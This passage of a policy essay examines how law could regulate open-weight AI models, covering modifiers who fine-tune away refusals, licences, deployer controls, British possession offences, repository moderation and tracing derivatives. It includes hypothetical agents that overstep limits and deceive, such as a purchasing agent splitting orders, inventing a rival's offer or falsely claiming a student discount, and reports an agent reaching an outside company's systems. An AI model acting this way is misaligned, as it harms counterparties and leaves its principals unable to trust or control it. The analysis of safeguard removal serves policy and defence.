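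Fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen industrial data would usually not count as a substantial modification, but fine-tuning it on hate speech or changing its weights to disable refusals normally would. Hacker and Holweg criticized a consultation draft of the Commission's guidelines, and their criticism still applies because the final version kept the one-third threshold.

Under one proposal, legislators would replace the choice between full duties and none with two tracks. People who make substantial changes would have to carry out a risk assessment, proportionate to those changes, before putting the model on the market. People who make minor changes would only have to check for consequences and keep records, though they would remain subject to ordinary liability. Small firms could use templates and established codes of conduct.

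Hacker and Holweg call the wider arrangement federated compliance, because the developer and the modifier each do part of the work. The developer tests the original model in general conditions and publishes the results. The modifier repeats those tests on the changed version, compares the results, and adds tests for its intended use. Suppose the original refuses 190 of 200 requests for help with fraud, and a version fine-tuned on a company's sales emails refuses only 120. If the new version also answers the ten that the original answered, those ten point to a fault in the original, and the other 70 failures come from the fine-tuning.

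This division makes sense because developers cannot foresee every use of their models, and modifiers know their own data and customers. Hacker and Holweg want developers to deposit original versions in a voluntary repository so that others can compare them with modified versions. Anyone who modifies an open-weight model already has the original and can test it without asking the developer, which is one way the division suits these models.

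Cooperation is harder because the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a modifier exists, and therefore cannot warn them about a newly discovered fault or ask about their results. A criminal would not scan the training data, and an honest modifier could scan it and still miss the problem. A law firm, for example, would find nothing alarming in its contracts, even if training on them had weakened the model's safeguards. Only testing the model would reveal this, but people who make minor changes would not have to test. A short standard test for every modified model that a business puts into service would fill this gap at little cost.

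### Regulating the modifier, the developer or neither

Williams and colleagues start from the same problem but are more reluctant to regulate modifiers. They compare three options: imposing duties directly on modifiers, imposing duties on the original developer, and relying on guidance and existing liability law. Governments could combine these options.

Direct duties would let a regulator act against a modifier who had made a model dangerous. Honest modifiers would also know what the law required of them, and even a simple registration requirement would let the regulator see who was changing which models. But a regulator would struggle to supervise so many people, and the cost would fall hardest on small firms. Some would leave the market, and others might ignore the rules because they expected nobody to check.

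Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge the risks. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because someone with the weights can examine and correct a model more thoroughly than someone with only API access.

Duties on the original developer would fall on fewer companies, most of them with more money and expertise. But Williams and colleagues warn that regulators would have no direct power over anyone who made a harmful modification. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the developer was forbidden to do itself. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the duties would be impractical for open models. The table compares their main examples of these duties for hosted and open-weight models.

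| Duty on the original developer | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test how people might modify the model | Possible | Possible before release |
| Leave a safety margin for likely changes | Possible | Possible before release |
| Inform modifiers about the model's abilities and limits | Possible | Possible |
| Prohibit risky changes in the licence | Possible, and the developer can cut off access | Possible, but the developer will rarely learn of a breach |
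| Vet modifiers | Possible | Impractical once copies circulate |
| Limit fine-tuning, monitor it and revoke access | Possible | Impossible |

For open weights, what remains is mostly the release duty that Tse and colleagues describe, along with information and licence terms. If legislators rely on the developer alone, nobody has a duty to deal with changes the developer did not foresee.

Voluntary guidance is quicker to introduce than legislation and lets governments test a requirement before making it compulsory. It can also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care when someone sues. But a careless modifier can ignore guidance, and a lawsuit normally comes after the harm.

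Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first and including the risks of modification in any law that regulates developers. They would impose duties on a small group of modifiers only if harm continued. They would wait partly because, in 2025, they found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm. They acknowledge that proving a modification caused harm is difficult. This is especially true for open-weight models, so the small number of cases is weak evidence that modified models are safe.

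If duties on modifiers do become necessary, Williams and colleagues would first ask whether the original model is already regulated. If it is, a modifier would have duties after intentionally or knowingly making a significant change to its safeguards, or if they had some other reason to believe that their change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or much better performance on dangerous tasks. Heavy use of computing power could be another sign of such a risk. They suggest a threshold of, for example, 10% of the computing power that brings an original model under regulation. With a European-style threshold of 10²⁵ operations, this would be 10²⁴, and the ten-hour run would use less than 0.004% of that.

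Modifiers in this group would have to register, and explain what they had changed and what they planned to do with the model. They would then have to show either that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had controlled the risk, for instance by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

### Purpose and publication

The test of intentional or knowing change would cover someone who deliberately removed a model's refusals, even with very little computing, but not the law firm that weakened them by accident. Proving what a modifier knew is harder than counting the operations used in training, but the training data often provides evidence. A dataset of harmful requests and compliant answers has few innocent explanations outside research and security work.

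A narrower rule would depend on the purpose of the modification. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would create an offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. A ban on models designed for one crime is easy to justify because such a model has almost no lawful use. Most modified models are less specialised. A version that no longer refuses any request could help someone commit fraud or write a crime novel, and no one can tell from its weights which use its maker intended.

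The law could instead impose duties when the modifier publishes the new version. Someone who removes a model's safeguards for private use endangers only the people they could harm themselves, but someone who uploads the result lets others use it without having to remove the safeguards. The person who publishes a modified model also has the same control before release as the original developer had. A consistent rule would require both to take reasonable care before publishing, with lighter duties for harmless changes.

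Publication is also easier for a regulator to detect than private training, since it leaves a file and often an account name, but the account may be anonymous and people can share weights privately. A rule that covered modifiers only when they published would miss some important business uses. Under the European Commission's interpretation, a company can place a model on the market even by using it internally, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A bank that altered a model to screen its customers would fall outside a publication rule, so it would need duties as a deployer.

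### What a licence can pass on

A developer can also try to bind modifiers through the licence for the weights. Meta's Llama licences, for example, incorporate an acceptable use policy and require anyone who redistributes a model to include a copy of the licence. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to identify the modifications most likely to create unacceptable risk, prohibit them in the licence and enforce the prohibition. The licence might also make the modifier pay any resulting fines.

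A model's licence terms may have a weak legal basis. Software licences usually rely on copyright, which makes it unlawful to copy a program without permission. A user who breaks the terms can lose that permission. But it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because it generally protects human creative work and a training program calculates weights automatically. A developer could argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the model's design. The answer may differ between countries.

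Without copyright, the developer would have to rely mainly on contract law, and a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads the model from its official page and clicks to accept the terms has probably agreed, but someone who gets a copy from a stranger may not have.

Even a valid licence does little to restrain modifiers unless the developer enforces it. The developer must discover the breach, identify the modifier and sue, possibly in another country, with little prospect of recovering its costs. It may also have no commercial reason to enforce the licence, since a popular derivative can attract users to its other models. Someone defrauded with the help of a modified model usually cannot sue under the licence, because they are not a party to it. Large companies are more likely to obey a licence, because they have reputations to protect and lawyers who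 read the terms, but they are also less likely to remove a model's refusals for criminal purposes.

Many open-weight models come with permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, that allow people to use, change and redistribute the model for any purpose if they meet simple conditions like keeping the copyright notice. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy.

European law gives some developers a reason to choose licences of this kind. According to the FAQ, the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models require a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A developer that prohibited certain uses or changes might therefore lose the exemptions, depending on how the Commission interprets the condition. This does not affect models with systemic risk, which cannot have the exemptions. For smaller models, legislators who want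 licences to carry safety terms should state clearly that developers can include such terms and keep the exemptions.

A licence can still be useful as a warning. If it clearly prohibits disabling safeguards, a modifier who has read it will find it hard to claim ignorance. The prohibition could help a regulator prove that a change was intentional or that the modifier knew of the risk. This works only if a statute imposes the legal duty, so that the duty applies whether or not the licence is enforceable.

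### Lawful reasons to loosen refusals

Many people need a model that refuses fewer requests. Moderators have to classify threats and racist abuse, and fraud investigators may want realistic scam messages to train bank staff. Williams and colleagues give the example of a cybersecurity firm that modifies a model to make it better at defence. Safety researchers also remove a model's refusals in order to test it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A ban on removing safeguards would also prohibit these tests, which a release duty depends on.

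Hugging Face turned to open-weight models in 2026 because closed ones had blocked its investigation of the break-in. The reports of the case do not show that it altered the models' weights. But if the open-weight models had also refused, altering one to remove its refusals might have been the quickest solution. A company in that position can't wait weeks for a regulator's permission.

The proposals would treat such a company differently. Hacker and Holweg normally count removing refusals as a substantial modification, but make an exception for compelling measures to reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues' sketch would require the company to register if the original model was subject to regulation, because the company had knowingly changed the safeguards. The company could then meet the safety requirement by keeping the model on isolated machines. Williams and colleagues would also consider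 an exemption if the original developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

An exemption for approved professions would be easy to administer, but it would favour established firms. It could exclude a volunteer who maintains widely used software or a hospital technician responding to a cyberattack. Legislators could instead leave private modification unregulated and impose duties on anyone who knowingly removes a dangerous model's safeguards and publishes the result. Hugging Face could then alter a model for its own investigation without asking permission. A regulator that wanted to know about private changes to the most dangerous models could let people report them after an emergency.

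Publication would still create hard cases. A security firm may want to share its altered model with other defenders, but the same file would help attackers. The firm could share it with vetted partners, as Z.AI did in the first stage of releasing GLM-5.3. But some partners might leak the weights, and small defenders would have more trouble getting access.

This rule would also exempt a criminal who removed a model's refusals and never shared the result. A regulator supervising modifiers would be unlikely to discover that person anyway, and a ban on private changes would mostly restrain people willing to obey it. Lawmakers would have to address such cases through rules on using the altered model or, more controversially, on possessing it.

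## Duties of those who deploy, use or possess a released model

A model without refusals can harm people only once someone runs it. Whoever runs it decides what it can read, which tools it can use and whether a person checks its actions. A business that runs a model is a deployer, and regulators can usually find that business. The deployer of an open-weight model also has much of the control the developer gave up, because it can filter requests, keep records and switch off its own copy.

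### Building a lawful system around an unreliable model

Buytaert distinguishes between a model, which only produces outputs, and an agent, the software that uses the model to carry out tasks. A model can write a command to delete a database, but the command will run only if the agent, the computer and the database allow it. A company can therefore put an unreliable model inside a system that rarely breaks the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest strict liability for deployers. A court applying that rule should judge the agent with its permissions and checks, since the model may never have been able to do harm on its own.

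Suppose a company downloads gpt-oss-120b and runs it on its own servers as a purchasing agent. An employee asks it to buy toner by Friday at the lowest price. The agent could break the law in several ways, and the company could stop each at a different point.

| What the agent might do | What could stop it | How that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a supplier without a legally required certificate | The ordering software accepts only suppliers whose certificates staff have checked | The certificate has expired since the check |
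| Split a $2,800 order into three to stay below a $1,000 legal threshold | The software adds up related orders over a month | The agent describes the orders differently |
| Use a leaked password to read a supplier's private price list | The agent can reach only listed websites and cannot log in to them | The price list is on a listed site with weak security |
| Invent a rival's offer to get a discount | A second program compares each message with the quotes on file | The lie is about something that is not on file |
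| Pay a company under sanctions | The payment system checks the recipient against the official list | The company uses another name |

Choosing a better model reduces the number of attempts, but the other controls are still needed. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, gpt-oss-120b achieved 96% compliance, which would still mean about eight violations in 200 purchases, and its compliance fell sharply when an employee pressured it.

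Permissions are more dependable because they work whatever the model tends to do. If the ordering software rejects uncertified suppliers, the agent can't order from one, even under a deadline or after fine-tuning. Buytaert also mentions rate limits, which would cap the agent's hourly orders, and rollback, which would let staff undo its actions. The agent must not be able to change these controls, since an agent that can edit the list of approved suppliers can approve any supplier. Isolation can also fail, as Meta found when Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems.

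Software can enforce a list or a spending limit, but deciding whether a message is deceptive takes judgement. The company could have a second AI model check each message before the agent sends it. O'Keefe and colleagues report that AI models are improving rapidly at legal reasoning. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. They also warn that a test can mislead if its questions are unlike real cases or have leaked into the training data. The checker may also cause violations, such as discrimination. An agent that has learned that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman. A purchasing checker could learn to distrust suppliers with foreign names, so the company would have to test for discrimination as well as missed fraud.

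Lawyers could settle the unclear cases, but O'Keefe and colleagues note that consulting one about every legal question would make an agent far less efficient. Ordinary human approval would also slow the agent down. If it proposes 200 purchases a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each, the reviews take ten hours. Reviewing only the 20 largest takes one hour, but would probably miss the split toner order. The reviewer also needs to see the original quotes and certificates, because the agent's summary might leave out whatever makes the purchase unlawful.

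Logs help the company find violations that the other controls missed, since the text the models produced in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment usually mentioned the rule being broken. The law firm Cooley explains in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that a company hosting its own model takes on monitoring use, controlling access and fixing vulnerabilities. The company must also comply with privacy law, which could limit how long it keeps records about employees and suppliers.

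### What a deployer can know about the model

A deployer did not train the model and usually cannot examine its training data. IT Brew describes the training data of open-weight models as a black box and concludes that businesses need to evaluate the models rigorously. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish between evaluating a model alone, evaluating it as part of a larger system, and evaluating a person who has access to it. The developer can evaluate the model alone, but the other two evaluations depend on knowledge of suppliers, software and staff that only the deployer has.

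The purchasing company could therefore build a copy of its ordering system that sends no real orders and replay several hundred past purchases in it, changing some so that a certificate has expired or a manager demands that the agent ignore the rules. It could count how many unlawful orders the agent attempted, as a measure of the model, and how many got through, as a measure of the model and controls together. If the agent attempted 100 and the controls stopped 99, the company would know that it depended heavily on the controls and should not loosen them.

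Testing alone won't reveal everything the company needs to know. It should ask the developer for:

- the results of any law-following tests, with the standing instructions used and the countries whose law they covered
- known failures, including those the developer chose not to fix
- the date when the training data ends, so that the company can supply newer rules
- evidence of whether the safeguards survive ordinary fine-tuning
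- a digital fingerprint of the files, so that the company can check that it has the genuine version

Cooley advises companies to investigate where weights came from, particularly if someone has modified them or the company got them through an intermediary. A fingerprint would show that a file differs from the original, but not what the changes do.

European law does little to help the company get these documents because, as Cooley points out, the AI Act's open-source exemption removes some duties to inform businesses that build on a model. A model below the systemic-risk threshold can still perform poorly as a purchasing agent, and its deployer may have no contract with the developer. Cooley warns that companies hosting their own models may also lack the indemnities that many hosted services offer, which can cover claims over harmful or discriminatory outputs.

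Legislators could require any company that releases a model for business use to publish a short sheet with this information, while exempting volunteers and universities. The developer already has most of it. A deployer that cannot get the information could still use the model to draft emails, but it would be harder to show reasonable care if it let the model spend money.

### Who acts when someone finds a fault

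If a researcher discovers that a company's model approves any invoice containing a certain phrase, the model's developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

Open-source software has had this problem for decades. Buytaert describes how Drupal's security team keeps a reported vulnerability private while it prepares a fix, then releases the fix with an advisory for site owners to upgrade. This gives honest users a fair chance to protect themselves before attackers learn about the vulnerability.

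Model developers could adopt the same procedure, but it would work less smoothly. A software fix can change just a few lines, whereas retraining a model may alter its behaviour in unrelated tasks, so every deployer would have to repeat its tests. Anyone who had fine-tuned the old version would have to fine-tune the new one. While they did this, criminals who read the advisory could start adding the phrase to their invoices.

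The deployer can act more quickly by blocking the phrase, requiring a person to approve every invoice, or suspending the agent until a corrected model is ready. Only the deployer can take these steps on its own system, so it should have the legal duty to act. The developer's duty should be to accept reports, warn the public, and publish a fix or workaround if it can. Anyone who has published a derivative should pass on the warning and check whether their version has the same fault.

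The deployer would have to watch for warnings and respond within a set time, perhaps a day for a fault that lets criminals take money. That duty should continue even if the developer has closed or is in a country where the courts cannot reach it. Cooley recommends contingency plans for losing access to a model. If the deployer had a second, tested model ready, it could stop using the faulty one without stopping its purchases. If the deployer discovered the fault itself, it should tell the developer, because other deployers would otherwise learn about it only from their own losses.

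### People who run a model at home

Private users can now run similar agents on their own computers. According to The DropTimes' *Open-Weight AI Is Reopening an Old Web Question* (2026), Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model optimised for local agents, in August 2026. A home user has no compliance department and probably keeps few logs. The law has to deal with people who order their agents to commit crimes and those whose agents commit crimes that nobody ordered.

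Existing law covers most people who instruct an AI to commit crimes. Someone who uses an agent to send emails defrauding a pensioner commits fraud, just as if they had written the emails themselves. Legislators have also created offences aimed at requests to AI. In February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force British offences of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult.

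A case in Kent shows how much enforcement depends on detection. UKNIP's *Strood Man First in Kent Convicted for Creating AI Deepfake Sex Images* (2026) reports that a 28-year-old man pleaded guilty in June to creating sexual deepfakes, among other offences. He had uploaded photographs from social media to AI platforms. Police found out because he was under a court order from an earlier conviction, and monitoring software on his phone flagged what he was viewing. A first-time offender running a downloaded model offline would have had neither monitoring software nor a platform that could report him.

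A separate duty to keep the model law-following would add little against someone who intends to commit fraud. That person wants a model that will help, and will not restore its refusals because a statute requires it. The duty would seldom lead to an arrest, though it might increase the sentence after one.

An agent may also break the law without being asked to. Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy two concert tickets as cheaply as possible and, without her knowledge, it gets a discount by falsely claiming that she is a student. O'Keefe and colleagues say it would be unjust to hold a person fully responsible when their agent uses criminal means to carry out an innocent order. Fraud generally requires dishonesty, and she has not been dishonest. Whether she should still compensate the seller is a question for liability law.

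She could not have tested the model as the purchasing company did, and she may not have known that a student discount existed. The law could reasonably require her to leave the standard safeguards on, set a spending limit and stop the agent if she learned what it was doing. It could require more of whoever built the agent software. Most home users will probably install a finished product, whose maker can require approval before every payment and show the user the agent's messages to the seller. That maker should have a deployer's duties, even though the model runs on the user's computer.

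Some users fall between these cases. A man might close every warning without reading it after telling his agent to get the tickets by any means. A court could treat deliberately ignoring a clear warning as knowledge. But if software makers respond by displaying dozens of vague warnings, ignoring them will be very weak evidence of knowledge.

### The British possession offence

Making it a crime to possess a dangerous model would let police act before anyone used it. Britain has done this for one type of model. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program and information in electronic form, which should cover model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

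Child sexual abuse images were already illegal, including those made with AI. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says offenders were training ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the results. One webpage linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Possessing such models was still legal when the government published the factsheet in May 2026. The factsheet says the Act's new offence is aimed at these offenders and will not criminalise AI developers.

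The image-generator offence may not yet be in force. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on June 29, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police. Section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* generally lets ministers choose the starting dates. In August the official online text still marked the offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. In October, The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) described adapting a model to generate such images as already illegal. Ministers may have brought the offence into force in the meantime, or the article may have treated the date the Act became law as the offence's starting date.

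The defendant has a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the model was for; the prosecution does not have to prove that they knew. They also have a defence if someone sent them the model without being asked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect the intelligence agencies, Ofcom (the communications regulator) and people who prevent or investigate crime. The factsheet mentions a further power for ministers to let organisations possess these models to test them.

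### Extending the offence to models that break the law

The present wording would probably not cover a general-purpose model whose refusals someone had removed. Such a model might help to create abuse images, but the person who removed the refusals adapted it to answer every request, not for that particular use. The factsheet describes the targets as people who optimise models specifically for that use. A court is unlikely to stretch a criminal offence so far beyond its stated purpose, although a prosecutor could argue that the model "facilitates" the crime. To cover such models, Parliament would have to write a new offence, which would be difficult to define.

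If the offence covered any model that is not law-following, it could cover almost every model, since all the models in Hui and colleagues' experiment sometimes infringed copyright. Limiting the offence to models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed would be clearer, but it would still affect novelists and fraud investigators as well as criminals.

These people would have to delete their copies. Another part of the same Act bans possession of certain violent and incestuous pornography from November 6, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026), official guidance treats possession as a continuing act, so owners must get rid of existing images before that date. Nobody can tell from looking at a file of weights whether the model will help with fraud, whereas an owner can usually see what an image depicts.

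This makes it harder to prove knowledge fairly. A person who downloads a model advertised as "uncensored" has an obvious reason to suspect that it lacks refusals. But harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, so a prosecutor might argue that any law firm that trains a model on its contracts has reason to suspect a problem. The sample possession rule in *Law-Following AI* avoids this by covering only people who knowingly possess such an agent. Legislators who extended the British offence would do better to make the prosecution prove that the firm knew, rather than leaving the firm to prove that it didn't.

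Researchers would need stronger protection as well. A university team studying how safeguards fail might qualify under the defence for preventing crime, but it would have to risk a court rejecting that defence or wait for a minister's permission. The pornography offences include a defence of legitimate reason, and a similar defence here would protect the team without requiring it to persuade a court that its research counts as crime prevention.

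Searching for illegal models would also intrude on private life. The factsheet describes a scan that British border officers can use to check a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds. The Act lets officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect it contains such material. A similar scan could look for known model files, but a little extra training would produce a file that no longer matched. To find altered models, police would have to copy and test the files, a much deeper search of the owner's computer.

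Parliament chose a narrower rule for tools that create fake intimate images of adults. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, prohibits making and supplying these tools but not possessing them. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant had made or supplied the tool to create such images. Defendants are not guilty if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the consent of the person depicted. Adults can consent to such images, which may be why Parliament did not ban possession.

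This is a better precedent for models stripped of law-following, since they also have lawful uses. An offence of knowingly supplying one for criminal use would cover people who spread dangerous versions but would not make every downloader a suspect. Possession could remain an offence where the owner intends to commit a crime. The Fraud Act 2006 already prohibits possessing any article, including a program or electronic data, for use in fraud. Police would still need evidence of the owner's plans, such as a list of victims, to distinguish a fraudster from a novelist with the same model.

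### What the law of war suggests

O'Keefe and colleagues report that international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, mainly regulates how weapons are used rather than how they are designed. The International Court of Justice judged the legality of nuclear weapons primarily by the circumstances in which a state might use them. Some weapons are unlawful by design, however, such as biological weapons, which cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and poisoned weapons, which cause unnecessary suffering.

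The British offences follow a distinction similar to the one humanitarian law draws between weapons that are unlawful by design and weapons whose legality depends on how they are used. A model trained to produce child abuse images is comparable to the first kind, such as a poisoned weapon. A general-purpose model is comparable to the second, which favours duties on deployers and users over a ban on possession. The comparison is imperfect because humanitarian law mainly regulates states, which are much easier to identify than someone running a model at home.

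O'Keefe and colleagues give a reason to regulate the design of AI agents despite this preference. Such systems can be opaque, make systematic errors and behave unexpectedly, and a state may be unable to supervise them closely enough to correct these faults during use. Design rules also carry risks, since an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. A rule that applied only to the original developer of an open-weight model would leave a further gap, because an army could download the model and retrain it.

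Humanitarian law already requires states to assess the legality of a weapon before deploying it, taking account of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A similar rule could require a government to assess any agent with official powers, testing the complete system and repeating the test whenever it changed the weights, so the retrained version would also be covered. But the government would be assessing itself, and O'Keefe and colleagues observe that legal immunities and the prospect of pardons already weaken lawsuits and prosecutions against officials. An outside body would therefore need the power to inspect the agent and stop its use.

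## Hosts, cloud providers, chips and counterparties that keep some control

Home users who ignore the law are hard to track down, but few people use an open-weight model without help. Most users download it from a website, run it on a chip someone else made, and often rent the computer. Many uses also involve dealing with another person or company. Each of these parties can refuse something the user needs, though none can change the weights the user already has.

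| Party | What it can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | The files, their description and the account that uploaded them | To store or distribute the files |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account, payments and use of computing | To rent out computers |
| Chip maker | The buyer, and whatever the chip can check | To let the chip run a model without a certificate |
| Counterparty | The agent's messages and any credentials it presents | To make a deal, or to honour it afterwards |

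### What repositories check

Hugging Face is the most important repository. In July 2026 it hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces, apps that let people use a model in a web browser, according to the European non-profit AI Forensics. Buytaert would make distributors like Hugging Face responsible for provenance (the record of where a model came from) and for the integrity of the files. He chooses these duties because a repository controls what it displays about a model's origin and how it checks uploads.

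A partner company scans models hosted on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. The scan protects users' computers from viruses hidden in the files, but it doesn't test what a model will do, so a model trained to help with fraud can pass.

A model's behaviour is hard to judge because a moderator has to run the model and think of the right requests. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says that the risks of AI models require in-depth analysis, even more than those of static content.

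The company therefore relies heavily on reports from users. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. Everyone can see the complaint, but it also warns the uploader, and people who want the model can copy it before a moderator responds. A victim of sexual deepfakes may not want to complain in public.

### Removals in practice

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms, states that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts. Hugging Face's policy also bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or write malicious code. Yet Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that in July the platform held more than 6,500 models, about one in 450 of its total, whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In early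 October Hugging Face took down a model that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but it left similar models online, including others from the same account. It did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

Part of the difficulty is that the policy depends on what a model is designed to do. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. His point supports a duty on repositories, even though such a duty cannot stop an expert.

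GitHub, which hosts software code, has a more detailed test. Under *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, the company considers how a project's makers configure, market, document and support it. A page promising working ransomware would count against a model even if a security firm could use the same weights. But an uploader can avoid this test by writing no description. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored to harmful services, found that most of the Hugging Face repositories it traced from one archive had no meaningful description.

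Moderators can also be slow. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites models for making sexual images of celebrities that stayed on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite multiple removal requests. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that Hugging Face had removed some such tools after investigations the year before, but still hosted many others.

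Hugging Face should find Spaces easier to police, because they usually run on its own servers, where it could filter the output. A letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) reports AI Forensics' finding that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces readily altered a photograph of a clothed woman to make her appear undressed. A company that runs a tool for the public has much of a deployer's control, and the law could give it a deployer's duties.

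A vague duty to remove harmful models would also give repositories a lot of discretion. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but kept essentially equivalent models of President Biden. For consistent removals, legislators would have to define the prohibited models themselves and require repositories to give reasons and hear appeals.

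### Mirrors

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. This suggests that payment processors can influence a repository faster than a regulator can. But Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Its users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

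The episode shows how easily a takedown can move models instead of removing them, but also that the people who copied them still wanted a large, free and reliable host. *Monet* found the same dependence on a large host at CivArchive, a site that indexes such models and publishes no takedown procedure. The study traced 3,820 of the site's mirrored files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore disable thousands of copies by acting against those accounts. The account owners could upload the files elsewhere, but casual users would have more trouble finding them.

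Screening uploads avoids this problem because the repository acts before distributing the model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) cites Civitai's own figures, according to which the site had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material but removed only about five to ten models a month. The figures don't show how many prohibited models got through.

A takedown notice achieves less once copies have spread. Hugging Face's *Takedown notices* lists one that Meta sent in March 2023 about its LLaMA model, whose weights had just leaked. Hugging Face could remove its copies, but people were also sharing the weights directly. Software Heritage, which archives public source code, has a related problem with cooperative mirrors. Its *Takedown notices on mirrors* explains that deleting a file from the main archive does not delete it from the mirrors, because each mirror has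 to follow its own country's law. A model repository could at least tell known mirrors what it has removed and why, so that their operators can decide whether to do the same.

### Tracing derivatives

A repository that removes a model can use its digital fingerprint to block identical files, but it needs other methods to recognise altered copies.

One method is a watermark that the developer builds into the model before release, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt or a faint pattern in the weights. Casper and colleagues report that common changes, including fine-tuning and merging two models, can make watermarks undetectable. Some schemes resist removal better but still do not survive distillation into a new model.

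Heritage inference uses statistical tests to estimate whether two models are related, and it needs no preparation by the developer. It works because a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, while models trained separately have very different weights. Researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct model family trees. Casper and colleagues warn that charting a platform as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The methods also mostly assume that a model has a single parent, and they may fail if someone disguises a model's origin.

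A repository could reduce the work by comparing new uploads only with models it has already removed or that a regulator has listed as dangerous. Suppose it receives 2,000 uploads a day and compares each with 100 such models. If 0.1% of comparisons produce a false match, there will be 200 false matches a day. Unless a person checked these first, the repository would block many innocent uploaders' models.

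These tests show where a model came from, but not who changed it or whether it still meets legal requirements. They would be most useful for passing on warnings. If researchers found a fault in a popular model, the repository could label every derivative it had identified, including those whose makers had not named the original. Finding derivatives that people run privately is much harder, because most tests need the weights. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that works from a model's outputs, which could help investigators who can only send questions to a suspect service.

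### What a repository could have to do

Buytaert compares AI rules to those on drinking and driving. Many US states hold a bar liable if it serves a visibly intoxicated customer who then injures someone. The bar doesn't have to investigate customers' plans, but it has to respond to obvious signs. A repository could have a similar duty to act when a model's page advertises a crime, or when it receives good evidence of one.

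European law already works partly this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly when it finds out. The Act also rules out a general duty to monitor everything users store. But it protects people only against content that some other law makes illegal, and few laws prohibit a general-purpose model just because it no longer refuses harmful requests.

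Legislators could add a duty to keep provenance records. The uploader would have to name the parent model, describe the changes and state whether the changes weakened any safeguards. The repository would display these answers, check the named parent with a heritage test and keep the uploader's contact details in case of a serious complaint. This would help businesses that want a lawful model know what they are downloading. Criminals could lie or go elsewhere, but the repository could remove a model because of a lie alone, without first proving what the model can do.

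### What cloud providers can see

Large models need powerful chips, which many people rent from a cloud provider. If the provider runs the model and customers only send requests, the provider is a deployer and can monitor use. If it only rents out the machine, the customer installs the model. The provider then knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and how much data goes in and out, but usually not what the chips are computing. Some chips offer confidential computing, which encrypts data even during processing so that the cloud provider cannot read it.

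The law could require cloud providers to verify customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies run such checks on foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Such reports could cover the original developer, whose training run may occupy thousands of chips for months, but they would miss most people who modify a model. Fine-tuning for ten hours on one chip, as in the earlier example, would look like any other small job. So would running gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI designed to fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

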